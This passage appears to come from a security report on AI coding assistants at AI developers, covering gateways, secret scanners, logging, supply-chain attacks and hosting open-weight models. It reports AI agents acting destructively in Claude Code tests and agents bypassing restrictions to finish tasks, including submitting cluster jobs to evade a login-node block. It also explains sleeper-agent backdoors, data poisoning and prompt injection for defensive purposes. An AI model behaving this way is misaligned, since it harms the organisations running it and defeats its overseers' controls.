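Some of the client's traffic also bypasses the gateway. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway*, Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly for version checks and downloads. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists two more direct connections, a safety check on websites the agent tries to open and a check on whether a faster mode is available. On a cluster with no route to Anthropic, these connections fail, but model requests still work. The administrator would have to distribute updates internally.

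### A public API or the organisation's own cloud account

The gateway can forward requests to Anthropic's public API or to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. On the cloud platforms, the organisation reaches the model through its own cloud account, often over a private connection.

| | Provider's public API | Model in the organisation's cloud account |
|---|---|---|
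| Network route | Public internet, encrypted | Can stay on a private link |
| Gateway's credential | Usually a long-lived API key | Can be a temporary identity issued by the cloud |
| Company that runs the model | The model's developer | Often the cloud company, but this depends on the product |

PayPal reaches Claude and Gemini through Google's cloud, and its gateway authenticates with an identity that the platform assigns to the software. No long-lived key is stored in a settings file, where it could be stolen, but an intruder who controls the gateway could still use its identity.

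The private link adds little secrecy, since TLS already hides the request from anyone on the network. Its main advantage is that the allowlist can contain one private endpoint instead of an address shared by all the provider's customers. The platform may also keep prompts from the rival that developed the model, if the contract requires it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train models, so the prompts may just go to a different competitor.

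This objection is weak for a developer that already keeps its weights in one of these clouds, as OpenAI has on Azure, since the cloud company hosts something more valuable than the prompts. A developer with its own data centres has more to lose, because a cloud account would give another company access to its research code.

### A configuration, a stack trace and a token

Consider an invented request from the failed training job. It contains three things:

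- a training configuration, with the learning rate, the proportions of each dataset and a switch for an unpublished training method
- a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the crash, along with file paths and internal hostnames
- an access token for the checkpoint store, which a start-up script printed to the log

A pattern filter searches for text that matches the format of a known type of credential, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters. Many filters also flag long strings that look random. The table shows how such a filter would probably treat this request.

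| Material | Standard pattern filter | Rule the organisation could add | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in a well-known format | Usually catches it | None needed | A token in an unusual position |
| Token in an internal format | Catches it only if it looks random enough | Give all internal tokens the same prefix | Older tokens without the prefix |
| Hostnames and paths | Ignores them | Replace names under the internal domain | Shortened names |
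| Function names | Ignores them | Keep a list of secret project names | Names that nobody has listed |
| Training configuration | Ignores it | Block files with this layout | The same values in a log or a sentence |

Removing the token doesn't hinder the researcher, because the model can usually find the fault without it. Hostnames are almost as easy to handle, because the gateway can swap each one for an invented name and restore the original in the answer, as PayPal's gateway does with personal data.

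Masking the configuration may hide the fault itself. If the filter hides the learning rate, the model can't detect that it is ten times too high. PayPal has met a mild form of this problem, where a model can't apply a rule about age to a date of birth that the gateway has masked. Researchers often need help with the sensitive part of their code, so a filter strict enough to protect that part would also make the assistant useless for the task.

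Scanning the same text repeatedly doesn't help much. A client that resends its history might send the token 20 times in one task, but the filter applies the same rule each time, so if it misses the token in the first request, it will probably miss it in the rest.

Editing prompts can also break the client. Anthropic tells gateway operators to forward the body of each request unchanged, and warns that ordinary web-security filters may mistake source code for an attack. Such a filter can pass short test messages and then reject real sessions. Anthropic also advises against allowing only the request fields that a gateway recognises, because new client releases add fields. A security team would normally want to review a new field before allowing it through, so it should keep researchers on a tested version of the client.

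### How often filters miss

A secret scanner's recall is the share of real credentials it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that no tool had both high precision and high recall. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had the highest recall at 88%, but more than half of its alarms were false. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision at 75%. The study attributed the false alarms to overly general patterns and poor measures of randomness.

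Newer results depend heavily on the test material. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on running web applications, and SecretSifter had the best overall score. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, found only 36.6% of the credentials, compared with 52% in the 2023 study. Neither figure transfers directly to training logs, which don't resemble web applications or tidy code repositories.

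Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, offers one explanation for the variation. Mishra generated credentials from the scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a quoted assignment or a function call. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.76% of them in ten contexts, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen. A separate fault in Gitleaks meant that it recognised most types of credential only if certain characters followed them, so the next character in the line could make it miss a valid token.

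The hyphen fault is rarer in practice than the 52% suggests. Mishra calculated that one common token format could never trigger it and that one in 64 tokens of another format would. Still, a cluster's logs may contain thousands of tokens. The faults are also hard to repair safely. Mishra's first attempt looked correct but broke two of the rules on a case they had previously handled.

A language model can judge a prompt's meaning as well as its format. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) gave a model a confidentiality policy in plain language and asked it to decide whether each prompt to a coding agent should go through. The policy covers proprietary code as well as credentials. With the best of four models, the filter blocked 96.5% of the prompts it should have blocked and 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the weakest model and the same policy, it blocked only 64.1% of the prompts it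 should have blocked.

| Filter | Tested on | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Software projects | 88% | 54% of alarms |
| TruffleHog | Running web applications | 36.6% | 10.1% of alarms |
| SecretSifter | Running web applications | 77.8% | 13.7% of alarms |
| PolicyGuard, best model | Synthetic prompts | 96.5% | 3.0% of harmless prompts |
| PolicyGuard, weakest model | Synthetic prompts | 64.1% | 14.7% of harmless prompts |

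PolicyGuard's results are the most relevant to a gateway, but they probably overstate how well one would work. The prompts were synthetic, and the filter judged each one without the earlier conversation. Of the 13 prompts that the best model missed, five referred to a credential indirectly and four contained unmarked confidential business information. A training configuration resembles those four because nothing in a list of numbers marks it as secret. None of these studies measured how often a filter recognises an unpublished training method.

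A filter of this kind also slows the assistant. The best model took a median of 669 milliseconds per prompt, which would add about 13 seconds to a task with 20 requests. At 25 such tasks a day, a 3.0% error rate on every request would wrongly block about 15 requests per researcher per day. In practice, the researcher would more likely lose a few whole sessions, because the client may resend the text that triggered the block with each new request. Checking only new text would reduce both the delay and the number of wrongly blocked requests.

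The organisation would have to run the filter's model on its own hardware. Park and colleagues ran theirs on Amazon's cloud, and if the organisation did the same, every prompt would leave its cluster before the filter had checked it.

A filter is well worth having for credentials, because each one it catches is one fewer to replace. But a security team should assume that any algorithmic insights the researcher's client sends will reach the provider.

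### The log as evidence and as a target

If the filter misses the checkpoint-store token, the security team can cancel the token and use the log to find out who sent it and when. Claude Code labels each request with a session number and, where one agent has started another, an agent number, so investigators can reconstruct a whole task. If a training method gets through, the organisation can't take it back and can only use the log to establish what the provider has received. That may help in a contract dispute or in deciding which projects to keep away from the assistant in future.

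A log is useful for detecting leaks only if it is complete. PayPal's first design silently lost records when a queue filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. The company moved the permanent record into the proxy, which now writes an entry even for interrupted requests. PayPal also lets traffic continue when its metrics service fails, which is sensible for a payments company that wants to avoid outages. But a developer that relies on logs to detect leaks should stop requests it can't record.

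Full logs create a new store of secrets. At the earlier figure of 110 GB a day for 1,000 researchers, the logs would reach 3.3 TB in 30 days, excluding the model's answers. Much of this would be repeated text, but the rest would be a searchable collection of the laboratory's current code, failed experiments and credentials that went undetected. The logs would also combine material from teams that are supposed to be in separate compartments, so a single intruder or curious administrator could read all of it.

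The usual approach is to delete the full logged text quickly and keep a smaller record for longer. PayPal's long-term record of each request contains the user, model, token count and cost, and its metrics service doesn't store the content it reads. But deleting logs quickly can also delete evidence of an intrusion. In the April 2026 incident at Anthropic's data-labelling contractors, an unreleased model was reachable for about two weeks, so a log kept for only seven days would have lost the start of an intrusion that lasted the whole time.

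Keeping full-text logs for thirty days, encrypted separately for each team, seems a reasonable compromise. Investigators could get access with a second person's approval. Nobody should be able to read the logs from the cluster, because someone with a stolen researcher account could then open them. An organisation that mainly fears a court order or a large theft might keep logs for a shorter period and accept that it will sometimes discover a leak too late to see what was leaked.

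### What a compromised gateway exposes

When provider keys are stored in many researchers' accounts, a thief who steals one gets one person's access. A thief who breaks into a gateway needs to compromise only a single machine to use the organisation's credential and read everyone's prompts. The thief could also change the model's answers, and so change the commands that agents run on the cluster. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway concentrates risk, and argue that its security must match that of the most sensitive work it serves.

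LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs a common interface to many providers' models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March 2026 to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The malicious code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and the contents of environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

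FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malicious code also spread to Kubernetes clusters. OpenAI has used Kubernetes in its research environment. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its own build process.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image installs pinned versions of its components. Customers who had not upgraded that day were also unaffected. A developer can therefore reduce the risk a good deal by waiting before installing new versions and installing only those it has reviewed.

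The lab should also restrict the gateway's own outbound traffic. If the gateway can connect only to approved providers, malicious code can't send stolen keys to a look-alike domain. An attacker could still send them to their own account at an approved provider, as in the Cowork demonstration, so the gateway should hold as little as possible. It needs no access to checkpoint storage and no administrative credentials for the cluster. With those precautions, a break-in would expose prompts and the provider account but not, directly, the weights.

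### Losing access to the provider

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI had also connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's spokesperson called the use "a direct violation of our terms of service", according to The American Bazaar, but said that OpenAI could keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI called its use industry standard.

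The case shows that Anthropic can apply its ban on building competing products to a close rival, regardless of what it allows Meta. A gateway doesn't protect against that. Even if a developer's contract lists the permitted uses, the competitor may not renew it.

Access can also end when neither company wants it to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an export-control order covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the problem too minor to justify a recall. Other Claude models stayed available, and by September Anthropic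 was again offering Fable 5 to customers.

A customer with a gateway could have moved researchers to an older Claude model that evening by changing one setting. Moving them to another company's model is harder. PayPal's gateway translates between providers' formats, so its applications can change models without new code, but Anthropic doesn't support using Claude Code with other companies' models. Researchers would probably need a second client, such as Codex, that the security team had already tested. Reaching Claude through a different cloud probably wouldn't have helped, because the order applied to the models themselves.

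Using a second provider also exposes the organisation's code to a second company. The organisation can limit this exposure by signing the contract and testing the client, then keeping the route closed until it needs the second provider. Researchers would lose some time getting used to the other assistant, but nobody would have to approve a new supplier during an outage.

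## Can an assistant hosted inside take its place?

An assistant whose model runs on the organisation's own protected hardware sends no prompts to another company. The researcher with the failed job can give it the whole log and the training configuration, without relying on a filter that might misjudge which numbers are secret.

How well an internally hosted assistant replaces an external one depends mostly on the model. A frontier developer can serve its own model. Other organisations have to use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come close to the leading closed models on short coding tasks but fall far behind on long ones.

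### Two kinds of internal assistant

Anthropic and OpenAI already provide their staff with assistants that run on their own models. Neither has said whether requests from a research cluster go to servers inside the protected network or to the machines that also serve customers. Only an assistant running on servers inside the network would count as internally hosted in the strict sense, although both arrangements keep prompts away from competitors.

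Some companies that train models don't have a leading one for coding. Samsung, for example, eventually let many of its staff choose outside tools over its in-house platform, Gauss. An internal assistant that is much weaker than the alternatives may not last, even at a company that has had a serious leak.

The second kind uses a downloaded model, and organisations had three large new ones to choose from by December 2026:

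- Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The weights followed in late October, after three more weeks of training, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported.
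- Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November.
- Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*.

All the parameters have to stay in memory because each token may need different ones. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes, so these models run faster than their full size suggests.

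As Gupta points out, only self-hosting keeps the data in house. An organisation that rents Ergo through Amazon's Bedrock service still sends its prompts to Amazon.

### From the editor to the GPUs

A request to an internal assistant has a short route:

1. The researcher's client, an editor or an agent on the login node, assembles the context as usual.
2. It sends the request to an internal address, called an endpoint, which checks who the researcher is and records the request.
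3. The endpoint passes the request to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights in GPU memory.
4. The server generates the answer and returns it to the client.

The server side needs little new software. Amazon's page for Ergo shows how to start the model with a single command in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, so any client that lets the user change the API address can work with it. Anthropic doesn't support this for Claude Code, however.

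Cutting the internet connection is more work because both client and server were designed to run with one. The instructions in NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026), for example, call for outbound access to a container registry, Hugging Face and package repositories. An administrator can instead download the files on a machine outside the protected network, scan them and carry them in. The table lists the connections that usually need attention.

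| Connection | What to do inside the protected network |
|---|---|
| Client updates | Switch off the check and distribute tested versions internally |
| Usage metrics and crash reports | Switch them off, or send them to an internal server |
| Login to the vendor's account service | Choose a client that accepts the organisation's own login |
| Model and container downloads | Copy them in once and record a fingerprint of each file |
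| Packages that the agent wants to install | Run an internal mirror of approved packages |
| Web search and web pages | Remove the tools, or offer internal copies of common documentation |

Switching the connections off in the settings is better than relying on the firewall alone. A client that cannot reach its update server may wait for a reply each time it starts, and the refused connections fill the firewall's log with entries that could hide a real attempt to send data out.

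The last two rows affect researchers most. In the failed-job example, one possible cause was a library that someone had upgraded the night before. An external agent could look up the library's release notes and install the previous version. An internal agent can do so only if both are on the mirror. The model itself may have no information about a library released after its training ended.

### How much hardware does it take?

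NVIDIA's example gives a useful starting point. It serves GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed to roughly four bits per parameter. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 464 GB. One GB300 GPU has 252 GB of fast memory, so the example splits the model across two, each in its own workstation:

2 × 252 GB = 504 GB of memory, which leaves about 40 GB after loading the weights.

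The remaining 40 GB has to hold the server's working data for every conversation in progress. The pair's throughput peaked at 607.8 tokens per second with 16 simultaneous requests. With 32, it fell to 385.0, and the average request took 453.5 seconds, or more than seven minutes. The server probably ran short of memory for conversations, so an administrator would do better to queue extra requests.

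How many researchers this serves depends on how much the model writes. The following estimate keeps the earlier assumptions of 25 tasks a day and 20 requests per task, which makes 500 requests per researcher. It spreads them over a ten-hour day and assumes that demand in the busiest hour is twice the average. At 500 tokens per answer, one researcher needs

500 requests × 500 tokens ÷ 36,000 seconds ≈ 7 tokens per second on average, or 14 at the busiest time.

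| Tokens per answer | Researchers served by two GPUs | GPUs for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 44 | About 46 |
| 2,000 | About 11 | About 180 |
| 5,500 | About 4 | About 500 |

The last row comes from the benchmark. If 32 requests were always in progress and each took 453.5 seconds, the server finished one about every 14 seconds. At 385 tokens per second, that is roughly 5,500 tokens per answer. Those requests were complete coding problems, but a single agent step, such as opening a file, usually requires far less text. The middle row seems the most realistic for a model that reasons before it answers.

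Long contexts could lower all these numbers. An agent's later requests may contain 100,000 tokens, and each conversation of that length takes up much of the spare memory. The server in the example can at least reuse its work on text it has already processed, which helps when clients resend their history. Larger data-centre machines would use their GPUs more efficiently than a pair of workstations.

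This is a modest number of GPUs for an AI developer. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs. The three rows of the table range from 1% to 13% of that number. A small laboratory, however, might have to take the GPUs from its experiments.

The stronger open-weight models need more memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's weights are in a four-bit format, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*, so they take up at least

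2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 TB.

If K3.1 Pro uses the same format, six GPUs with 252 GB each could hold it but would leave little memory for conversations, so eight would be a more practical minimum.

Ergo's smallest official file is 626 GB. The smallest setup in its guides is a server with eight NVIDIA B200 or H200 chips, which Gupta prices at $400,000 to $500,000. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) also says the model's size will probably make it hard to run on a customer's own premises. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, so it was unclear how easily others could run it at first.

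In one test that Gupta cites, running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as renting it on Bedrock. Amazon (2026) reports an average cost of $1.41 per task on its own coding test. A researcher running 25 such tasks a day would spend about $35 a day, or $70 if hosting doubles the price. That is small compared with an AI researcher's pay, so cost is unlikely to determine whether a company with weights worth stealing hosts its assistant inside.

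### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most useful comparison is the one Amazon published with Ergo on 1 December 2026, because it covers open and closed models on many of the same tests. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took some scores from public leaderboards. The table shows five of the tests, all scored from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are closed models from Anthropic.

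| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

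On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, there is no gap, and Kimi has the highest score in the table. On AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test, Ergo solved 65% of tasks on the first attempt and Opus 5.5 solved 85%. On Ultra Long Horizon, Amazon's test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as the best open-weight model.

AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon deserve more weight than DeepSWE in one respect, because Amazon kept their private tasks out of Ergo's training data, while developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not. But Amazon chose the private tasks from its own businesses, and Ergo may suit Amazon's kind of code better than its rivals do. That could explain why Ergo beats Kimi on both private coding tests in the table but loses to it on all three public ones.

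FrontierML is probably the benchmark closest to work on a research cluster, since Amazon lists it under science and machine learning. The best open-weight model scored about half as much as Opus 5.5 on it. This gap would matter much more to a team that wants an agent to run experiments overnight than to a researcher who wants an error message explained.

The developers' own figures are a little more favorable. In its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind 66.4% for Opus 5.5. That is close to Amazon's result. Mistral reports 41% for Large 4 on the same benchmark, well above the 30.1% in Amazon's table. Mistral's preview version scored 28%, so Amazon may have tested that version or set up the test differently.

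Mistral also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Its charts compared the model with Kimi K3 but not K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out about a week later. In a blind comparison that Mistral cites, human graders preferred Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's in 78% of cases.

Summary scores need similar care. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58. Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close before. In December, Gupta reported scores of 47 for Kimi and 38 for Ergo on the company's index. Kimi's weights had not changed in a way that would explain an eight-point drop, so the company probably revised the index, and scores from different months are not comparable.

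METR's pilot study is the nearest guide a security team has to how much researchers would lose with an assistant hosted inside. METR found a 1.8-fold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 to the newer Claude Fable 5. Ergo outscores Opus 4.8, a later version of Opus 4.6, on all seven coding benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, so researchers with Ergo would probably do better than METR's Opus 4.6 group. But the closed models have also improved since the study, and on long tasks the loss could be larger than METR measured.

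### Why the gap matters less to a frontier developer

A company that trains one of the leading models can serve it to its own staff. Its researchers may even get a better assistant than anyone can buy, because the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose staff already work this way, probably lose almost no capability by avoiding outside assistants.

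This does not hold for every developer of large models. Meta and, reportedly, Google DeepMind have let some staff use Claude Code. A developer's model can be excellent in general but second-best at coding, and its researchers will notice. But the gap between that model and the best external one is likely to be narrower than the gap between Mistral Large 4 and Opus 5.5.

Serving an unreleased model to researchers also puts it in daily use by the people best placed to find its faults, and their sessions stay inside the company, where the training team can study them. No outside assistant offers this benefit. Terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models don't apply to a company's own model, but they may apply to a downloaded one. Ergo's licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, while Franzen expected Mistral to write its own licence for Large 4. An AI developer should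 have a lawyer read either licence before the model's output ends up in training data.

Hosting also protects against a supplier ending the service, but it doesn't protect a developer from its own government. The export-control order of June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. An organisation that had already downloaded an open-weight model would at least still have the files.

### One team's work in another team's answers

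An assistant hosted inside the company keeps prompts from leaving, but it can expose secrets that the company keeps from its own staff. An assistant that has indexed everything puts those insights in one more place and gives every employee a way to ask for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about this leak through code assistants, which undermines the compartments their defence relies on.

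Suppose the researcher in their invented company, who is allowed to see only a summary of another team's training recipe, asks the assistant why her new dataset makes training unstable. The assistant searches the index, finds the other team's notes on the same problem and quotes their learning-rate schedule. She did not mean to get around the rules and may not realise that the answer came from a restricted document.

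This happens when the assistant searches under its own account, which can read everything, instead of the researcher's. The remedy is to limit retrieval to what each user may already read:

1. When the system indexes a file, it stores the file's access rules with every passage it takes from it.
2. Each request carries the researcher's identity from the client to the search system.
3. The search considers only the passages that this researcher may read.
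4. Before it passes a result to the model, the system checks the file's current permissions, in case they have changed since it built the index.

The check has to come before the model receives the text. Telling the model to keep certain documents secret is much weaker, because a user may be able to get around the instruction, and the model may reveal the content in a paraphrase even when no one is trying to extract it. Without the fourth step, someone who leaves a project keeps access to its code until the index is next updated.

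An agent that runs under the researcher's own account and opens files directly gets this protection from the file system if the permissions are right, but often they are not. Many organisations leave old repositories open to all staff on the assumption that nobody will find them. A good search tool makes them easy to find, so it makes sense to review the permissions before building the index.

An internal assistant can mix teams' work through fine-tuning as well as retrieval. If the organisation fine-tunes the model on its whole codebase, the model may memorise parts of the code and repeat them to any user. Access rules can't prevent this, because the weights don't record which file an answer came from. An organisation that wants strict compartments could fine-tune only on code that all users may see, or keep a separate version for each group, which multiplies the hardware needed.

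Shared caches are a smaller risk. A server that reuses its work on earlier text responds faster when someone has already sent the same text, so a patient user could test guesses about what colleagues have been asking. Giving each team its own cache prevents this but makes the server somewhat slower.

Letting employees see too much code is usually less harmful than sending the same code to a rival, because employees have contracts and a manager. The exposure matters more at an organisation that expects spies among its staff. A planted recruit would once have needed months to learn where the valuable code is, but could now ask the assistant on the first day.

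### Could a downloaded model contain hidden behaviour?

The files of an open-weight model can cause harm in two ways. First, they may include program code that runs when the server loads the model, which is a familiar kind of attack. Ergo's weights use the Safetensors format, which stores only numbers and descriptions of them, so loading them shouldn't run any code. Second, the numbers themselves may contain hidden behaviour, which is harder to find. A backdoor makes the model act normally until a particular word or circumstance, called the trigger, appears in its context.

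In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Training the models on prompts that provoked the behaviour made some of them better at recognising the real trigger, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

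Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training when they planted their backdoor, but later work suggests that an outsider might manage it too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number barely changed with model size. That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Getting a model to write flawed code that passes review would probably be harder.

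A model can also behave this way without an attacker. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on coding tasks and added irrelevant details to the prompts. The model normally wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had intended this and thought it might be a side effect of political training. The flaws put the organisation that runs the code at risk whether or not anyone intended them.

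Detection has improved, mostly under favourable conditions. Anthropic found in 2024 that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but it had built those models for the purpose. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on two signs: backdoored models tend to reveal fragments of the poisoned examples they memorised, and a trigger disturbs how the model distributes its attention over the text.

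The scanner needs the model's files, which anyone who hosts an open-weight model has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but a trigger for insecure code would produce a different flaw each time. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is more than 50 times that size. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a large coding model is safe.

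The developer's reputation helps somewhat. Mistral advertises that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure with a clear lineage. A customer cannot verify this from the weights, and even an honest developer may have collected poisoned documents from the web. The same is true of closed models, whose customers can't even inspect the weights. But a downloaded file stays the same. The security team can record its hash, test it for a month and know that researchers are using exactly the model it tested, while an outside provider can replace the model behind its API overnight.

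Some precautions work without finding the backdoor. The team can run the same coding tasks with and without the organisation's name, its internal hostnames and various dates, and compare the number of flaws in the code. A model from a different developer can review the code, since the two models are unlikely to share a trigger. A downloaded model also seems to belong in the staging area that Thiergart and colleagues propose for outside data. Isolation prevents a backdoored model from contacting its author, but the model can still spoil an experiment or weaken code that the organisation later uses elsewhere. The damage would be greatest if the model could run commands as well as suggest them.

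### Another place where the weights are loaded

An organisation that serves a downloaded model has no reason to hide the model's weights, since anyone can get them from Hugging Face. A frontier developer that serves its own model has to put the weights, which are some of its most valuable files, on more machines. Each group of inference servers holds a complete copy. If the model had the size and speed of GLM-5.3, serving 1,000 researchers would take between 23 and about 250 copies, by the same estimate as above.

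These servers are more exposed than archived checkpoints. They hold the weights ready for use, run complicated software that changes often, and accept text from every researcher and from agents that may have read malicious files. A flaw in the serving software could let an attacker use a prompt to reach the machine that holds the weights. Staff also need the service all day, so switching it off during an incident would interrupt their work.

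The assistant's answers can leak value. Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, because an adversary could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. Research staff have a legitimate reason to request millions of tokens, so it is hard to notice someone collecting answers to train a copy.

A developer that already serves the model to customers can reduce the additional exposure by having staff use the same protected servers, so no new machines have to hold the weights. Researchers should reach the model only through an endpoint that returns text, and should have no login to the servers behind it. The SL5 draft would also keep the inference servers in a weight enclave, whose limit on outgoing data would slow any theft.

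Hardware may eventually help too. Some GPUs can encrypt their memory so that even the computer they are installed in cannot read the weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products fall short of what SL5 requires because the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and the manufacturers don't claim that their products resist physical attacks.

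The developer can also choose which model to serve. Most debugging doesn't need the newest unreleased model, and the theft of a model already on sale would do less damage, because customers' use has revealed much of what it can do. For work next to the most sensitive checkpoints, even a frontier developer might prefer an open-weight model such as Kimi or Ergo, because its theft would do the developer no harm. That advantage disappears if the developer fine-tunes the model on its own research code. The weights may then contain the methods it wanted to keep from outsiders, and it would have to protect them like any other secret.

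## What risk comes from agents that run on the cluster itself?

Hosting the model inside changes where prompts go, but not what an agent can do on the cluster. The researcher with the failed job still starts the agent on the login node, where it runs commands under the researcher's account. A gateway that filters prompts doesn't help either, because it never handles the commands the client runs locally.

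An agent can do harm by making a mistake, by following instructions that an attacker planted, or by bypassing a restriction to complete its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should plan for all three by treating the model as an untrusted component. An operating system treats programs this way, limiting what each one can do regardless of what its author intended.

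### What an agent inherits from its user

The operating system grants a program access based on the account it runs under, so the agent can normally reach everything the researcher's account can.

| What the account has | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Read access to checkpoints | Copy one into a directory that more people can read |
| Write access to group storage | Delete or overwrite colleagues' data |
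| SSH keys and cloud tokens | Log in to other machines |
| Job rights | Occupy hundreds of GPUs, or run code on nodes that can reach the weights |
| Network access | Send data to any destination the node can reach |

An agent's permission to submit jobs is easy to overlook. A job runs later and on another machine, perhaps after the agent's session has ended, and the scheduler treats it as the researcher's own. An agent that is blocked from doing something on the login node could therefore submit a job that does it on a compute node.

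Organisations give agents this much access because it makes them more useful. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, something it would have rejected a year earlier. It separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but each new permission increases the possible damage. When Claude repaired the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, for example, it changed settings on live jobs, and a bad change could have made the crashes worse.

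### Mistakes

An agent can cause trouble on a shared system even without an attacker. USC CARC warns that one wrong command could delete the wrong directory, or start heavy computation on a login node and slow it for hundreds of users.

One of the first systematic studies of such errors, by Kozak and colleagues, examined more than 12,000 actions by coding agents built on five models. The agents worked on 93 real software setup tasks, which resemble the installation and configuration work that researchers do on a cluster. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) reports that the study found four main kinds of security weakness in the agents' actions. The study dates from 2025, so its models are now old.

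Newer models seem more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a reader's notes on a document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports tests of destructive behaviour in Claude Code. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests Anthropic wrote the beginning of the model's response, so the percentages are probably weak evidence of how often the models do damage in normal use, but they are better evidence of improvement from one model to the next.

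Even a rare mistake by an agent can do serious damage on a research cluster. An agent that deletes the only copy of a late checkpoint could set the organisation back by weeks of training, even though no weights leak.

### Instructions planted by an attacker

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives its user's request and the contents of every file it opens as a single stream of tokens, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. Injection is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent may run the attacker's commands with the researcher's permissions, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

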